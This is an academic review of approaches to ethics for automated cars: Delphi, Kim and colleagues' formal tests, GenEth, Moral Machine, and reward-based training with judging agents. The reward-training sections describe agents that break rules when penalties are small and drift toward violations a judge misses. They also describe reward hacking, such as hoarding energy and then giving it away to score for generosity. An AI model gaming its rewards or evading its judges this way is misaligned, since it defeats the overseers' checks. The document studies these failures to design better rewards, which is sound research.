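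Contributory standards are also of limited use for judging a car. "Crossing into the oncoming lane counts against a manoeuvre" is probably true, but an engineer can't fail a particular drive just for crossing, because a blocked lane might outweigh it. Some principles that sound stricter are empty. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out that even a particularist can accept "Murder is always wrong" if "murder" just means wrongful killing. The duty of care among drivers risks being empty in the same way. "Drive with reasonable care" doesn't help if reasonable care means whatever care a driver ought to take, so an evaluator has to specify, for example, how much room to leave a cyclist.

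### Leaving the choices to law and owners

Etzioni and Etzioni doubt that cars need moral theory. They expect that a car that learns by observing people will pick up "what is common", including speeding, tailgating and even road rage, instead of what is ethical. They also reject programming a moral philosophy into the car, because every such philosophy eventually recommends something that many people find unacceptable. For example, Benjamin Constant objected to Kant that a strict ban on lying would oblige someone to tell a murderer where his victim is.

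Their alternative relies on the law and personal preferences, which people already use to guide their decisions. Society has made many decisions collectively through law, so a car should stop completely at a stop sign without deliberating. Where the law leaves a decision to individuals, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker, the car should follow its owner's preferences. Since most people never change default settings, Etzioni and Etzioni propose an "ethics bot", a program that infers an owner's moral preferences from her purchases and other behaviour. If she buys recycled paper and donates to the Sierra Club, her car would use the air conditioning sparingly and switch off its engine at stops.

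One objection is that some owners would speed through a school zone. Etzioni and Etzioni reply that the bot decides only what the law leaves open, and that society has judged those choices not to be significantly harmful.

This proposal is closer to Kim and colleagues' conclusion than it looks. A traffic code is an explicit standard that does not come from recordings of drivers. For stop signs, it is probably a better standard than any moral theory. But the law leaves open some choices that endanger other people. In one of Etzioni and Etzioni's examples, the law requires cars to yield to pedestrians, and the owner's preferences determine how much extra room to give them. The pedestrian bears the risk and has no say in those preferences. The bot also shares inverse reinforcement learning's difficulty in inferring preferences from behaviour, because someone may buy a Prius to protect the environment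 or to save money on fuel.

For rare emergencies that neither source covers, Etzioni and Etzioni would leave it to chance who is harmed, and have no-fault insurance compensate the victims. They describe these as once-in-a-million-miles situations, which most drivers would seldom meet. But a fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would meet about 100. A random choice would also be as likely to hit five people as one. They add that people should update the law or the bot if a situation recurs. With a large fleet, people would then have to decide a growing number of these cases in advance.

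### Disagreement about the right theory

An independent standard is not much use if nobody can agree on it. Kim and colleagues try to avoid choosing a single theory by drawing on several traditions. Their principles include respecting other people's autonomy and promoting their welfare. Drawing on several traditions makes the standard acceptable to more people, but someone still has to decide which ones to include.

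*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) leaves the choice of moral outlook to the user. Its system, MARS, ranks actions by how they affect a list of values, which the user sorts into levels of importance. In the paper's main example, Hal, a diabetic, will die without insulin and can take some from Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it scores +1 for Hal's life, −1 for Carla's life and −1 for property, and leaving it scores the opposite. A selfish Hal puts only his own life on the top level, so he takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives on the top level, where their scores cancel out for either action. The choice then depends on property, so he leaves the insulin.

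MARS calculates what follows from an outlook, but it cannot determine which Hal has the right one. An evaluator could still use such a system to see how much the disagreement matters. If a swerve fails under every outlook that people seriously defend, she can condemn it without settling which theory is true. Badea also suggests working backwards from the desired outcomes to an outlook that produces them, but an outlook chosen that way cannot independently test those outcomes.

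### Ethics as a technical manual

Another objection to top-down ethics, drawing on a 2004 article by the philosopher Julia Annas, is that top-down designs treat moral decisions like steps in a computer manual, which someone can follow perfectly without being wise. A doctor choosing which patient to treat first relies on experience that no manual could fully replace. The principles "deception is bad" and "undeserved suffering is bad" also don't settle what she should do when a lie would prevent suffering.

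Defenders of top-down design can reply that this depends on what people want from the machine. A manual may be enough for reliable behaviour where people hardly disagree about the right answer, even though it is not enough for practical wisdom. The machine would also stay predictable there, and people could find out how it reached a decision. People would still make the difficult decisions themselves.

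This division of labour works better in a hospital than on the road. A car can go from an uncontroversial decision, such as stopping at a red light, to a hard one in half a second, which is too little time to hand the decision to a person.

Much of the objection disappears when people use a principle only to judge the car. The car need not be wise for an investigator to ask whether its swerve was acceptable, and she can use her own experience to reject a clearly absurd verdict. The objection returns if engineers automate the judging, because a program that scores thousands of simulated drives applies its manual literally. If engineers then train the car to raise its score, the manual again guides how the car drives.

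### Principles and judgements that correct each other

Reflective equilibrium is a middle position between trusting people's judgements and trusting fixed principles. It comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed presenting many moral cases to many people and looking for patterns in their judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, recount that he later amended the method because people's judgements can share the same prejudices. By 1971 he thought ethics had to "work from both ends", using both judgements and principles.

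Someone who follows the method starts with judgements about cases and principles that seem plausible. When the two conflict, she revises whichever she has less reason to trust, and continues until they fit together. Suppose she believes that cars must never cross a double yellow line, but also that a car may cross one to pass a delivery truck that blocks its lane. She might add an exception to the principle. If she also believes that a driver who is running late may squeeze past a cyclist, she might give up that judgement because she has more trust in the principle that one person's hurry does not justify endangering another.

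Jiang and colleagues built Delphi as a step towards such a system, but acknowledge that it does not complete both parts. Its judgements come from 1.7 million annotations, mostly by educated, white Americans. Delphi responds to context fairly well. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples it had not seen in training, it matched the annotators' labels 92.8% of the time. That figure measures how well Delphi predicts this group's opinions, which Jiang and colleagues distinguish from moral correctness. They released the annotations without endorsing them.

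The public demo of Delphi, released in 2021, showed why the difference matters. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, and rated it as wasteful only at $15 billion. These verdicts are consistent with each other, but they suit the very rich. Delphi also had trouble with traffic law. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, and contrasts this with an emergency, when many people would overlook it.

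Jiang and colleagues needed a standard from outside the annotations to measure prejudice, so they used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted each one that Delphi disagreed with as a sign of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of all the statements and about 6% of those about socioeconomic groups. This test is close to what Kim and colleagues recommend, since it used an explicit principle to find faults that measuring agreement with the annotators could not have revealed.

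However, the measurement also confuses "is" with "ought". When Jiang and colleagues changed the wording to "poor people *should have* the right to own property", disagreement fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. They take this as evidence that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. It could also mean that Delphi had sometimes treated the original statements as descriptions of the world, where poor people often cannot exercise their rights. In that case, some of the original disagreement would reflect accurate description instead of prejudice.

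The team tried twice to add a standard that did not come from the data. In one attempt, Delphi+, they collected 78,131 queries from users of the demo, many of them about gender, race and other identities, and had annotators correct the answers. Training on these corrections reduced disagreement with the original human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. Ordinary annotators still supplied the answers, although a concern for justice had guided the choice of questions.

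The other attempt, Delphi-hybrid, uses ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". The system takes a case such as "mass genocide for the greater good", rephrases it and splits it into parts. Delphi judges each version and part, and the system also checks them against the rules. It then links contradictory judgements with logical constraints, some weighted more heavily than others, and looks for the overall verdict that violates the fewest constraints by weight. In this case, Delphi's judgement of "achieve a greater good" alone is positive, but the judgements against killing outweigh it, so the final verdict is negative.

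Delphi-hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on provocative cases from the demo and 2.0% worse on the original annotations. The loss is hard to interpret because the score would fall whether the rules had spoiled a good answer or corrected a bad label. The method also falls short of reflective equilibrium because it settles each case separately and changes neither Gert's rules nor what Delphi has learned. The people running it would have to make those revisions.

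Another possibility is to make the judgements fit each other, without using principles. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* tested this in 2026 on four language models. The method, internal coherence maximisation, uses no human labels. It searches for true-or-false labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not logically contradict each other. On a sample of Delphi's annotations, its labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. It also reduced the models' error rate on the human-rights statements from about 12% to 4.1%.

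Coherence therefore removed a good deal of measurable bias, which is encouraging for the middle position, but it does not replace an independent standard. The models had already learned from human writing, and the researchers could tell that bias had fallen only by comparing the labels with the Universal Declaration. A widely shared prejudice can also be coherent, like the verdicts on Christmas presents.

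### What a revisable standard costs

The middle position lets people's judgements change a principle, so a common prejudice can change it too. Suppose engineers begin with the principle that a car must not exceed the speed limit, but most raters approve of keeping up with faster traffic. Reflective equilibrium might lead the engineers to add an exception. A car that learned to speed from the same population would then satisfy the revised principle, although its behaviour would be no safer than before.

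Rawls wanted to count only considered judgements, which people make calmly and without a personal stake. This would exclude the judgement of a driver who is late for work. But deciding which conditions make a judgement trustworthy is itself a normative choice, and calm, disinterested people can still share a prejudice.

A partial remedy is to separate revising a principle from testing a car against it. Engineers could publish the principle before a test and forbid any change until the results are in, so that they could not adjust it to fit those results. They could then revise it for the next round, using judgements from people who did not supply the training data, and publish their reasons. The standard would not be independent of all human judgement, but no principle that Kim and colleagues could offer clearly is either. Evaluators mainly need a standard that is unlikely to share the particular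 mistakes in the car's training data.

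## Turning a moral principle into a test that a decision passes or fails

An evaluator who publishes a principle before testing a car must also specify what would violate it. She cannot tell from "Respect other people's autonomy" whether a car passes if it brakes for a pedestrian and the car behind runs into it. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) proposed that a machine could sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory ones by checking whether each action's maxim, the rule the agent acts on, is consistent. A related method from Kim and colleagues separates the moral part of such a check from the factual part.

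An evaluator first writes the decision as a rule that includes its reasons. From each moral principle she then derives a test proposition, a factual statement that must be true for the decision to satisfy that principle. Finally, she checks by observation whether the proposition is true. Kim and colleagues present their principles as necessary conditions and don't claim that the list is complete, so a decision that fails any test is wrong, but one that passes them all may still be wrong.

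### Action plans and the generalisation test

Kim and colleagues call the rule an action plan and write it as $C(a) \Rightarrow_a A(a)$, which means that agent $a$ takes the conditions $C$ to justify the action $A$. The conditions are the considerations the agent would give to justify what she does, not psychological causes, and the arrow does not stand for logical implication. For an automated car, the agent is the person who designs the software, so nobody has to decide whether a car can have reasons. Hooker and Kim (2018) had already taken this view of programmers in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*.

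The tests assume that reasons are universal, meaning that if certain reasons justify an action for one person, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because she wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would lock their watches away and she could no longer get away with it, so her plan works only as long as other people don't follow it.

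The generalisation test states this in symbols:

$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)\big) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\Big)$$

Here $\forall x$ means "for every agent $x$", $\wedge$ means "and", $P$ means "it is physically possible that", and $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that". In words, the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt her plan while her own reasons still applied and she acted on them.

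Kim and colleagues' first driving example is an ambulance that uses its siren and lights whenever they would get it to its destination sooner, whether or not there is an emergency. The test proposition is that it is rational to believe sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip. If most drivers would start to ignore the sirens, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical. The relevant evidence is how drivers would react, not whether they consider constant sirens wrong. However, drivers who are surveyed can only predict their reaction to something they have never experienced.

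### The utility test

The utility test compares the action with its alternatives:

$$\Diamond_a \Big( u(A \mid C) \ge u(B \mid C) \;\text{ for every } B \in E \Big)$$

Here $u(A \mid C)$ is the total expected benefit minus harm, for everyone affected, of taking action $A$ in conditions $C$. $E$ is the set of alternatives $B$ that are available in $C$ and pass the other two tests. The agent must be able to rationally believe that no alternative in $E$ would do more good overall, so an action is not wrong merely because a reasonable expectation turned out to be false. A crash investigator would have to ask what the designer could reasonably have expected.

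Kim and colleagues apply this test to a car that pulls out of a side street into moving traffic without waiting for a gap. In some places, drivers on the main road expect this and make room. Where nobody expects it, someone could crash, so waiting has the higher utility and the test proposition is false. The same software could pass in one city and fail in another, which seems right.

They suggest that an evaluator could infer what other drivers will do from popular views about acceptable driving, without treating those views as the moral verdict. This evidence is rather indirect, because many people may consider a manoeuvre rude even if it rarely causes a crash. Recordings of how often drivers make room would be better.

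McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that Kim and colleagues never define utility or explain how a machine would measure it. He also points out that a car that maximised utility, if asked to go and buy brie, might suggest something more beneficial to society. An evaluator can avoid that absurdity by comparing only different ways of driving to the shop, although the formula doesn't include this limit. But she still has to decide how to weigh injuries against delays before she can run the test.

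### The autonomy test

Under the autonomy principle, a person may not adopt a plan that she must rationally believe is incompatible with someone else's ethical plan, unless the other person has given informed consent. Kim and colleagues argue that someone who interferes with another person's plans for certain reasons must accept that others could interfere with hers for the same reasons. She would then contradict herself by deciding not to do what she has decided to do.

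For agents $a$ and $b$, the test is:

$$\Diamond_a P\big(A(a) \wedge A'(b)\big) \;\vee\; \neg\Box_a P\big(C(a) \wedge C'(b)\big)$$

The symbol $\vee$ means "or", $\neg$ means "not", and $\Box_a$ means "rationality requires $a$ to believe that". The plans are compatible if $a$ can rationally believe that both actions could happen. They are also compatible if she can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could never apply together.

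The second condition explains why some coercion is acceptable. Suppose a pedestrian intends to cross the street to catch a bus, as long as no cars are coming. She doesn't notice a car, and a bystander drags her back. She cannot both cross and be held back, so the first condition fails. But her plan applied only if no car was coming, and the bystander's applied only if one was, so the second condition holds and he has respected her autonomy.

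In the braking example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a fast-moving car while another driver follows closely behind. Braking would save the pedestrian but could cause a crash. Kim and colleagues conclude that braking is compatible with the plans of the driver behind, which require him to be uninjured, because one can rationally believe that he might avoid a collision, "even if this is improbable". Not braking is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, since nobody could rationally believe that she would escape death or serious injury. Only braking passes this test, so the driver in front should brake, and the other tests are unnecessary.

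*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), an earlier version of the work, adds that physics determines whether each of the two test propositions is true, so there is little point in asking people what they think of braking. This is probably the clearest case of a standard that does not depend on human behaviour or opinion.

### When a crash is only nearly certain

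Braking is surely right in most cases like this, but the autonomy test reaches that answer in a worrying way, because the operator $P$ lets an action pass as long as a harmless outcome is physically possible.

Suppose the vehicle behind the car were a coach full of passengers, and braking had a 99% chance of causing a fatal crash behind the car. Braking would still pass the autonomy test, and not braking would still fail it because it would certainly injure the pedestrian. The utility test compares only options that have passed the other tests, so it would not protect the passengers. If the pedestrian instead had a 1% chance of jumping clear, not braking would also pass the autonomy test, and the utility test would decide between the two options. A tiny change in the pedestrian's chance of escape would therefore determine whether the danger to the coach affected the decision.

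Goodall's swerving car, which pushed another vehicle into oncoming traffic, would also pass if it had any chance of missing that vehicle. A duty of care should rule out taking this kind of risk.

Hooker and Kim's 2018 version is less permissive. A plan violates autonomy if the agent must rationally believe that it interferes with other people's plans, and a driver who is 99% sure of causing a crash arguably must believe this. However, they don't analyse the concept of interference and assume that it is clear enough in practice. Another remedy would be to replace "possible" with a maximum probability of serious injury. That would require numerical estimates of risk, and someone would have to choose the maximum, since it can't be derived from the argument that reasons are universal.

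McDonald thinks the autonomy test is also too strict. Suppose two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie, and the first to reach the table takes it. Both guests can have their reasons at the same time, but they can't both take the slice, so the first guest fails the test although he has done nothing wrong. A driver who takes a parking space that another driver wants would fail in the same way. Kim and colleagues could reply that the second guest's real plan is to take the slice *if it is still there*, just as the pedestrian planned to cross if no cars were coming. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on how someone describes the plan.

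### How the description changes the verdict

The generalisation test has the same weakness. In Hooker and Kim's example, an ambulance driver uses his siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss, the traffic is heavy and he can get away with it. These circumstances are so rare that every ambulance driver could follow the plan without anyone stopping it, so the plan passes the test when it is described this way.

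Hooker and Kim therefore require the reasons to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's actual reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren when late to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that it is important to be on time, not anything to do with his boss. If all ambulance drivers acted on that reason, the city would crack down, so the plan fails.

This requirement works against a driver who leaves out his real reasons. It doesn't help with a driver who really would misuse the siren only for his boss, because the narrow description of his plan is accurate. To tell the two drivers apart, an evaluator has to know what each would have done in situations that never arose.

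A car that speeds raises the same difficulty. If its plan is to match the surrounding traffic whenever that traffic exceeds the limit, everyone could probably follow it. If its plan is to speed because that saves time and the police rarely stop anyone, universal speeding might well lead to stricter enforcement, and the plan would fail. An evaluator could ask the designers for their reasons if they had programmed the speeding deliberately, but not if a network had learned to speed from recordings, because then nobody would have adopted a plan to speed.

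### Applying the tests to a neural network

Kim and colleagues accept that their method limits how engineers can build a car. The part of the system that makes ethically relevant decisions must be rule-based, because it has to consist of action plans. In support, they quote a 2018 report that many companies were shifting to rule-based AI for self-driving cars. Tesla has since moved the other way, to an end-to-end network that contains no list of reasons and actions to test.

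They suggest that engineers could derive rules that approximate a learned system's behaviour and "perhaps" evaluate those rules instead. Goodall hoped to use the same technique to explain a network's decisions. But a verdict on an approximate rule applies to the network only where the two agree. A rule that matches the network in 99% of ordinary traffic could fail to match it in most emergencies, which are rare and matter most. The rule would also describe when the network brakes, and those circumstances need not be anyone's reasons for braking.

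McDonald raises a different practical objection. To run the tests, a machine would have to judge what it is rational to believe and imagine a world in which everyone acted on the same plan, which he considered beyond any machine that existed in 2022. Language models now readily answer such hypothetical questions, though a fluent answer may be wrong. But Kim and colleagues do not require the car to run the tests. People can work out the test propositions beforehand, and the propositions need not appear in the car's software. The objection is therefore much weaker when people use the principles only to judge the car.

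### Learning a principle from ethicists

The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson start from particular cases instead of first principles. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a "case-supported" approach, in which a machine chooses actions by a principle that a program has extracted from cases on which ethicists agree. The program, GenEth, builds on Ross's prima facie duties and tries to find a rule for deciding which duty should prevail when duties conflict.

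Their driving example is about when an automated system should take control from a human driver. The five duties are to prevent collisions, stay in the lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Each option gets a positive score for each duty it satisfies and a negative score for each duty it violates.

In one case, a driver alone in her car starts to brake for a bale of hay in her lane. She can't change lanes, and a vehicle close behind will hit her if she brakes suddenly. In the order above, taking control scores $(-1, 0, -1, 0, 2)$ and leaving her in charge scores $(-2, 0, 1, 0, -2)$. The preferred answer is to take control, so GenEth subtracts the second list from the first and stores $(1, 0, -2, 0, 4)$ as an example of a good choice. The same numbers with their signs reversed are an example of a bad choice. Unlike Kim and colleagues'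 autonomy test, this method treats the danger from behind as a matter of degree.

GenEth begins with a principle so general that every choice satisfies it. It then raises the minimum differences until no bad example satisfies the principle and every good one still does. From six cases, it produced:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\Delta_{\text{lane}} \ge 1 \;\;\vee\;\; \Delta_{\text{collision}} \ge 1 \;\;\vee\;\; \Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge 1\\
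&\vee\; (\Delta_{\text{speed}} \ge 1 \wedge \Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge -1)\\
&\vee\; (\Delta_{\text{lane}} \ge -1 \wedge \Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \ge -1 \wedge \Delta_{\text{speed}} \ge -1 \wedge \Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge -1)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each $\Delta$ is how much better one option satisfies a duty than the other. An option is acceptable if it meets any of the five conditions separated by "or". For example, the system should stop a driver from speeding heavily for no apparent reason, but not one who is taking a passenger to hospital. If someone questions a decision, engineers can trace the condition responsible to the cases that produced it.

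But the principle has a serious gap. Suppose that taking control would keep the car in its lane but hit a pedestrian, while the driver would leave the lane and miss her. Taking control meets the first condition because it is better at staying in the lane, and leaving the driver in charge meets the third because it is better at preventing harm, so the principle favours neither option. None of the six cases set lane-keeping against someone's safety, so GenEth could not learn from them that safety matters more. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases are few and expect further cases to refine the principle.

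To evaluate GenEth, five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about driving, search and rescue, and two medical subjects. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. The program had already learned from the cases in about 60% of the questions, including six of the eight about driving, so the test provides little evidence of how well the driving principle handles new situations.

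Hooker and Kim object that GenEth cannot adequately protect individuals. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to benefit ten thousand shareholders. In their view, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, but at only −2 if there were one shareholder. This would be a good objection to a system that adds up scores, but GenEth's principles set a separate minimum for each duty. If every condition included $\Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \ge -1$, no benefit could justify a larger violation.

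Kim and colleagues' objection to using intuition is stronger. In the 2019 paper, they point out that nobody can check whether ethicists' intuitions are reliable without another way to identify valid principles. An evaluator who had such a way might as well use it from the start.

GenEth's verdicts depend on what ethicists think, not on how people drive, so its principle could expose a bad habit that a car had copied. The main requirement that doesn't depend on the ethicists' opinions is consistency. If an ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction, and she has to change an answer or identify a morally relevant difference between the cases.

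Anderson and Anderson would not let machines make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine sometimes has to choose and that doing nothing is also a choice. A car already moving at speed is an example.

### Learning a principle from the public

In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) propose asking the public when experts cannot agree. Experts choose the features that may matter, researchers construct dilemmas from them, and members of the public choose between the options. A program like GenEth then extracts a principle from these choices, as both a rule for machines and a policy that people can read.

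Awad and colleagues demonstrated this with 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine website, using about 15,500 answers from about 1,200 people. In each dilemma, the two groups differed in number, in sex and in whether they were crossing legally. The majority always chose to spare those crossing legally, even when one person was crossing legally and two illegally. Awad and colleagues summarise this policy as "spare the legal over the illegal". They suggest that it could support protecting a car's driver when the people who would be harmed instead are breaking the law.

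The rule that the program extracted is more complicated. It includes minimum differences in the numbers of women and men spared, although legal status alone separates the preferred option from the rejected one in all 16 dilemmas. These conditions came from the search procedure rather than from the voters.

Awad and colleagues then used a second procedure to find a more readable principle, but their worked example mistakenly uses answers from an invented policy, which they had introduced earlier to explain the method, instead of the public's actual answers. Under the resulting principle, an option can pass even if it does up to three points worse on legality. With the public's answers, the same procedure would require an option to do three points *better*. As printed, the principle would allow sparing two women crossing illegally at the expense of one man crossing legally, which the majority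 rejected. An explicit principle has the advantage that a reader can find such an error by checking the arithmetic.

Even a reliable majority vote would not show that someone who crosses illegally has a weaker claim to life, and the quality of the votes is uncertain. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, doubted that visitors to a game-like website took the questions seriously, and used data from a virtual-reality driving experiment instead. She also built ethical theories into her statistical model as starting assumptions, but she did this to predict people's choices more accurately, not to judge whether those choices are right.

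In Awad and colleagues' proposal, experts choose the features independently of the public's answers, which can prevent some prejudices from reaching the final policy. If race never appears in a dilemma, for example, the extracted principle can't include it. In 2019, Kim and colleagues observed that leaving race out of Moral Machine was itself an ethical choice, so the result was neither an accurate picture of the culture nor a justified moral standard. Awad and colleagues concede that experts' choices can be debatable and biased, and suggest involving citizens in those choices too.

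### Stated principles with learned quantities

Much like Kim and colleagues, *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* uses explicit algorithms to make the moral decisions and machine learning to supply the quantities that the algorithms need, such as the probability of an outcome. Its system contains rival moral rules and treats them as equally justified, whereas theirs requires an action to pass several tests.

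The decision rules need different information. To maximise expected utility, a car needs the probability of every outcome and a number for how good or bad each one is. A satisficing rule, which accepts any option whose expected outcomes are all good enough, needs only a threshold. The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it needs a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities. Under a "principle of selection", the system activates a rule if and only if all the information that rule requires is available or easy to obtain and calculate.

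In Goodall's example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a bridge. Hitting it head-on would cause moderate injuries, while driving off the bridge or trying and failing to squeeze past would be worse. Maximin therefore favours hitting the bus. If the network could also estimate the chance of getting past, the system would activate utility maximisation too, which might favour trying to squeeze past.

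The paper acknowledges that active rules can conflict, but expects this to be uncommon because the information needed to maximise utility is rarely available in real life. It is odd to rely on this scarcity, because extra information can activate more rules but never switches one off. A car with better sensors and predictions would therefore face more conflicts. The availability of information is also not a moral reason to follow a rule. The paper accepts that the system might activate a rule that leads to disaster, but argues that a system with only one moral theory runs the same risk.

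The rules in this model do not depend on the data, and after a crash an investigator could find out which rule the car had applied and what numbers it had used. She might not be able to find out how the network calculated those numbers. This matters more for the badness of an injury than for the probability of a collision, which she can compare with crash records. If the network learned to rate injuries from people's choices, part of the moral judgement would still come from the data.

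## Principles that judge the system during training

Engineers can apply a principle while the system is still learning, when verdicts can change how the car drives. A verdict on a finished car can keep it off the road but doesn't change its driving. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a judge checks the action against the principle, and the verdict becomes a number in the reward. The training algorithm then makes well-rewarded actions more likely. After many repetitions, the policy may follow the principle even though the principle isn't written anywhere in it.

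The simplest method adds the verdict to the reward for the task:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{ethics}}$$

For a car, $R_{\text{task}}$ might reward progress towards the destination, while $R_{\text{ethics}}$ is negative whenever the judge finds a violation. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a violation matters compared with progress. The Ethical Decision Head had a similar ethics term, but its designers left it switched off.

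An ethical term does not have to contain a principle. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) describes a 2018 system by Wu and Lin whose ethical term measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from an average human's. If the average driver speeds, this term does not penalise a car for speeding.

The judge can be a person. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a "moral judge" responds when the agent violates an obligation, naming the obligation and the facts that gave rise to it. The agent then follows that judgement in every later situation with the same morally relevant facts. A numerical reward carries much less information. If a car gets −10 for passing a cyclist, the fault could be the gap, the speed or the decision to overtake, and the car can learn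 which only from many more attempts.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that breaking a rule gains the agent 1 point of task reward, and that the judge catches the violation one time in ten. If the penalty is $F$, the agent gains on average

$$1 - 0.1F$$

from each violation. This is positive for any penalty below 10, so breaking the rule remains worthwhile. In general, the penalty must exceed $g/p$, where $g$ is the gain and $p$ is the probability of a penalty. An agent that maximises reward will treat anything less as a price worth paying.

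A huge penalty is risky because judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly penalises 2% of harmless overtakes, a penalty of 50 takes an average of 1 point from the car's score per harmless overtake. A car that gains 1 point by overtaking would then have no reason to overtake, even when it is safe. The probability of getting caught can also fall during training, as the policy drifts towards violations that the judge tends to miss. If it falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the penalty has to exceed 20 to outweigh a 1-point gain.

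### Judges built from written rules

*A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) replaces the usual reward formula with judging agents, programs that apply explicit moral rules. The learning agents manage energy for buildings in a simulated neighbourhood and decide how much to consume, store, buy or give away. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* describes the judges in detail. Each judge represents one value: security of supply, affordability, environmental sustainability or inclusiveness (whether the buildings enjoy similar comfort). In one example rule, buying up to 100 watts supports sustainability and buying more violates it.

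Each judge labels every part of an action, such as the amount bought or stored, as moral, immoral or neutral. Its score is the number of moral labels divided by the total number of moral and immoral labels, or 0.5 if every label is neutral. For example, a judge that gives one moral and two neutral labels has a score of 1, and a judge that gives one moral and two immoral labels has a score of 1/3. The learning agent receives the average of the two, 2/3, as its reward. Agents don't need a separate task reward because the judge for security of supply already rewards them for meeting their own needs.

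Averaging the scores lets an agent make up for failing one value by satisfying the others. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 still give it 0.75. A second version, *AJAR* (2023), can use the lowest score instead, which would be 0 here. But if badly written rules cap one value's score at 0.2, the agent never receives more than 0.2, however well it does on the others, and it stops learning about them. As a compromise, *AJAR* also tests picking one judge's score at random, with low scores more likely to be picked. Given scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, this method picks the 0.1 in 75% of cases.

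AJAR's judges weigh arguments for and against an action, and some arguments defeat others. One purpose is to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, an agent might hoard energy and give it away a moment later to score well for generosity. The designers could add the argument "it hoarded energy in the previous step", which defeats "it gave energy away". They could also diagnose the problem by looking up which arguments had applied, whereas from rewards that alternated between 0.2 and 0.8 they could see only that something was odd.

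The team tested neighbourhoods of 26 and 101 buildings. With the rule-based judges, agents scored nearly 1 when judged only on affordability or only on security of supply, but about 0.5 when judged only on inclusiveness. With AJAR, they scored above 0.9 in every configuration. Some experiments began with one judge and added the others at intervals, because Chaput and colleagues want machines to adapt as society's moral standards change. According to the 2021 paper, the agents did adapt when the rules changed.

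However, the scores are simply average rewards, so they measure how well the agents satisfied the judges by the judges' own arithmetic. A score of 0.5 for inclusiveness is also what an agent gets when none of the rules applies. One of AJAR's scoring formulas is

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{1 + \text{arguments in favour}}{1 + \text{arguments against}}\right)$$

which gives full marks whenever there are at least as many arguments in favour as against. An agent with one of each scores 1, although a simpler formula in the same experiments would give it 0.5. A score of 0.9 under one formula could therefore describe much worse behaviour than 0.9 under another. Measuring how comfort varied between the buildings would be a better test of whether the agents shared energy fairly.

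### HAVA and the agent's reputation

Chaput and colleagues' judges apply only written rules, which cannot easily cover every unwritten driving custom. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines mandatory safety and legal norms, written by people, with social norms that a model learns from examples. If the two conflict, the mandatory norm takes priority. HAVA replaces any action that breaks a mandatory norm with the nearest permitted one, and uses the reward to encourage compliance with both kinds.

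Varys and colleagues don't add an ethical term. They multiply the task reward by the agent's *reputation*, a number $w$ between 0 and 1 that changes after each action:

$$w_{t+1} = \min\big\{\, w_t + \alpha(e^{w_t} - 1) + 0.001,\;\; \delta_t \,\big\}$$

Here $\delta_t$ measures compliance with whichever set of norms the latest action satisfied less well. It is 1 for full compliance and falls to 0 as the action moves further from what the norms allow. A violation therefore damages the agent's reputation immediately, but restoring it takes a series of compliant actions. The number $\alpha$ sets how quickly reputation recovers. An agent with no reputation needs 4 compliant actions to recover fully if $\alpha = 10$, and 45 if $\alpha = 0.1$.

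The agent's positive rewards are multiplied by $w$ and its negative rewards by $2 - w$, so a car with a reputation of 0 gets no reward for making progress and double the penalty for delays.

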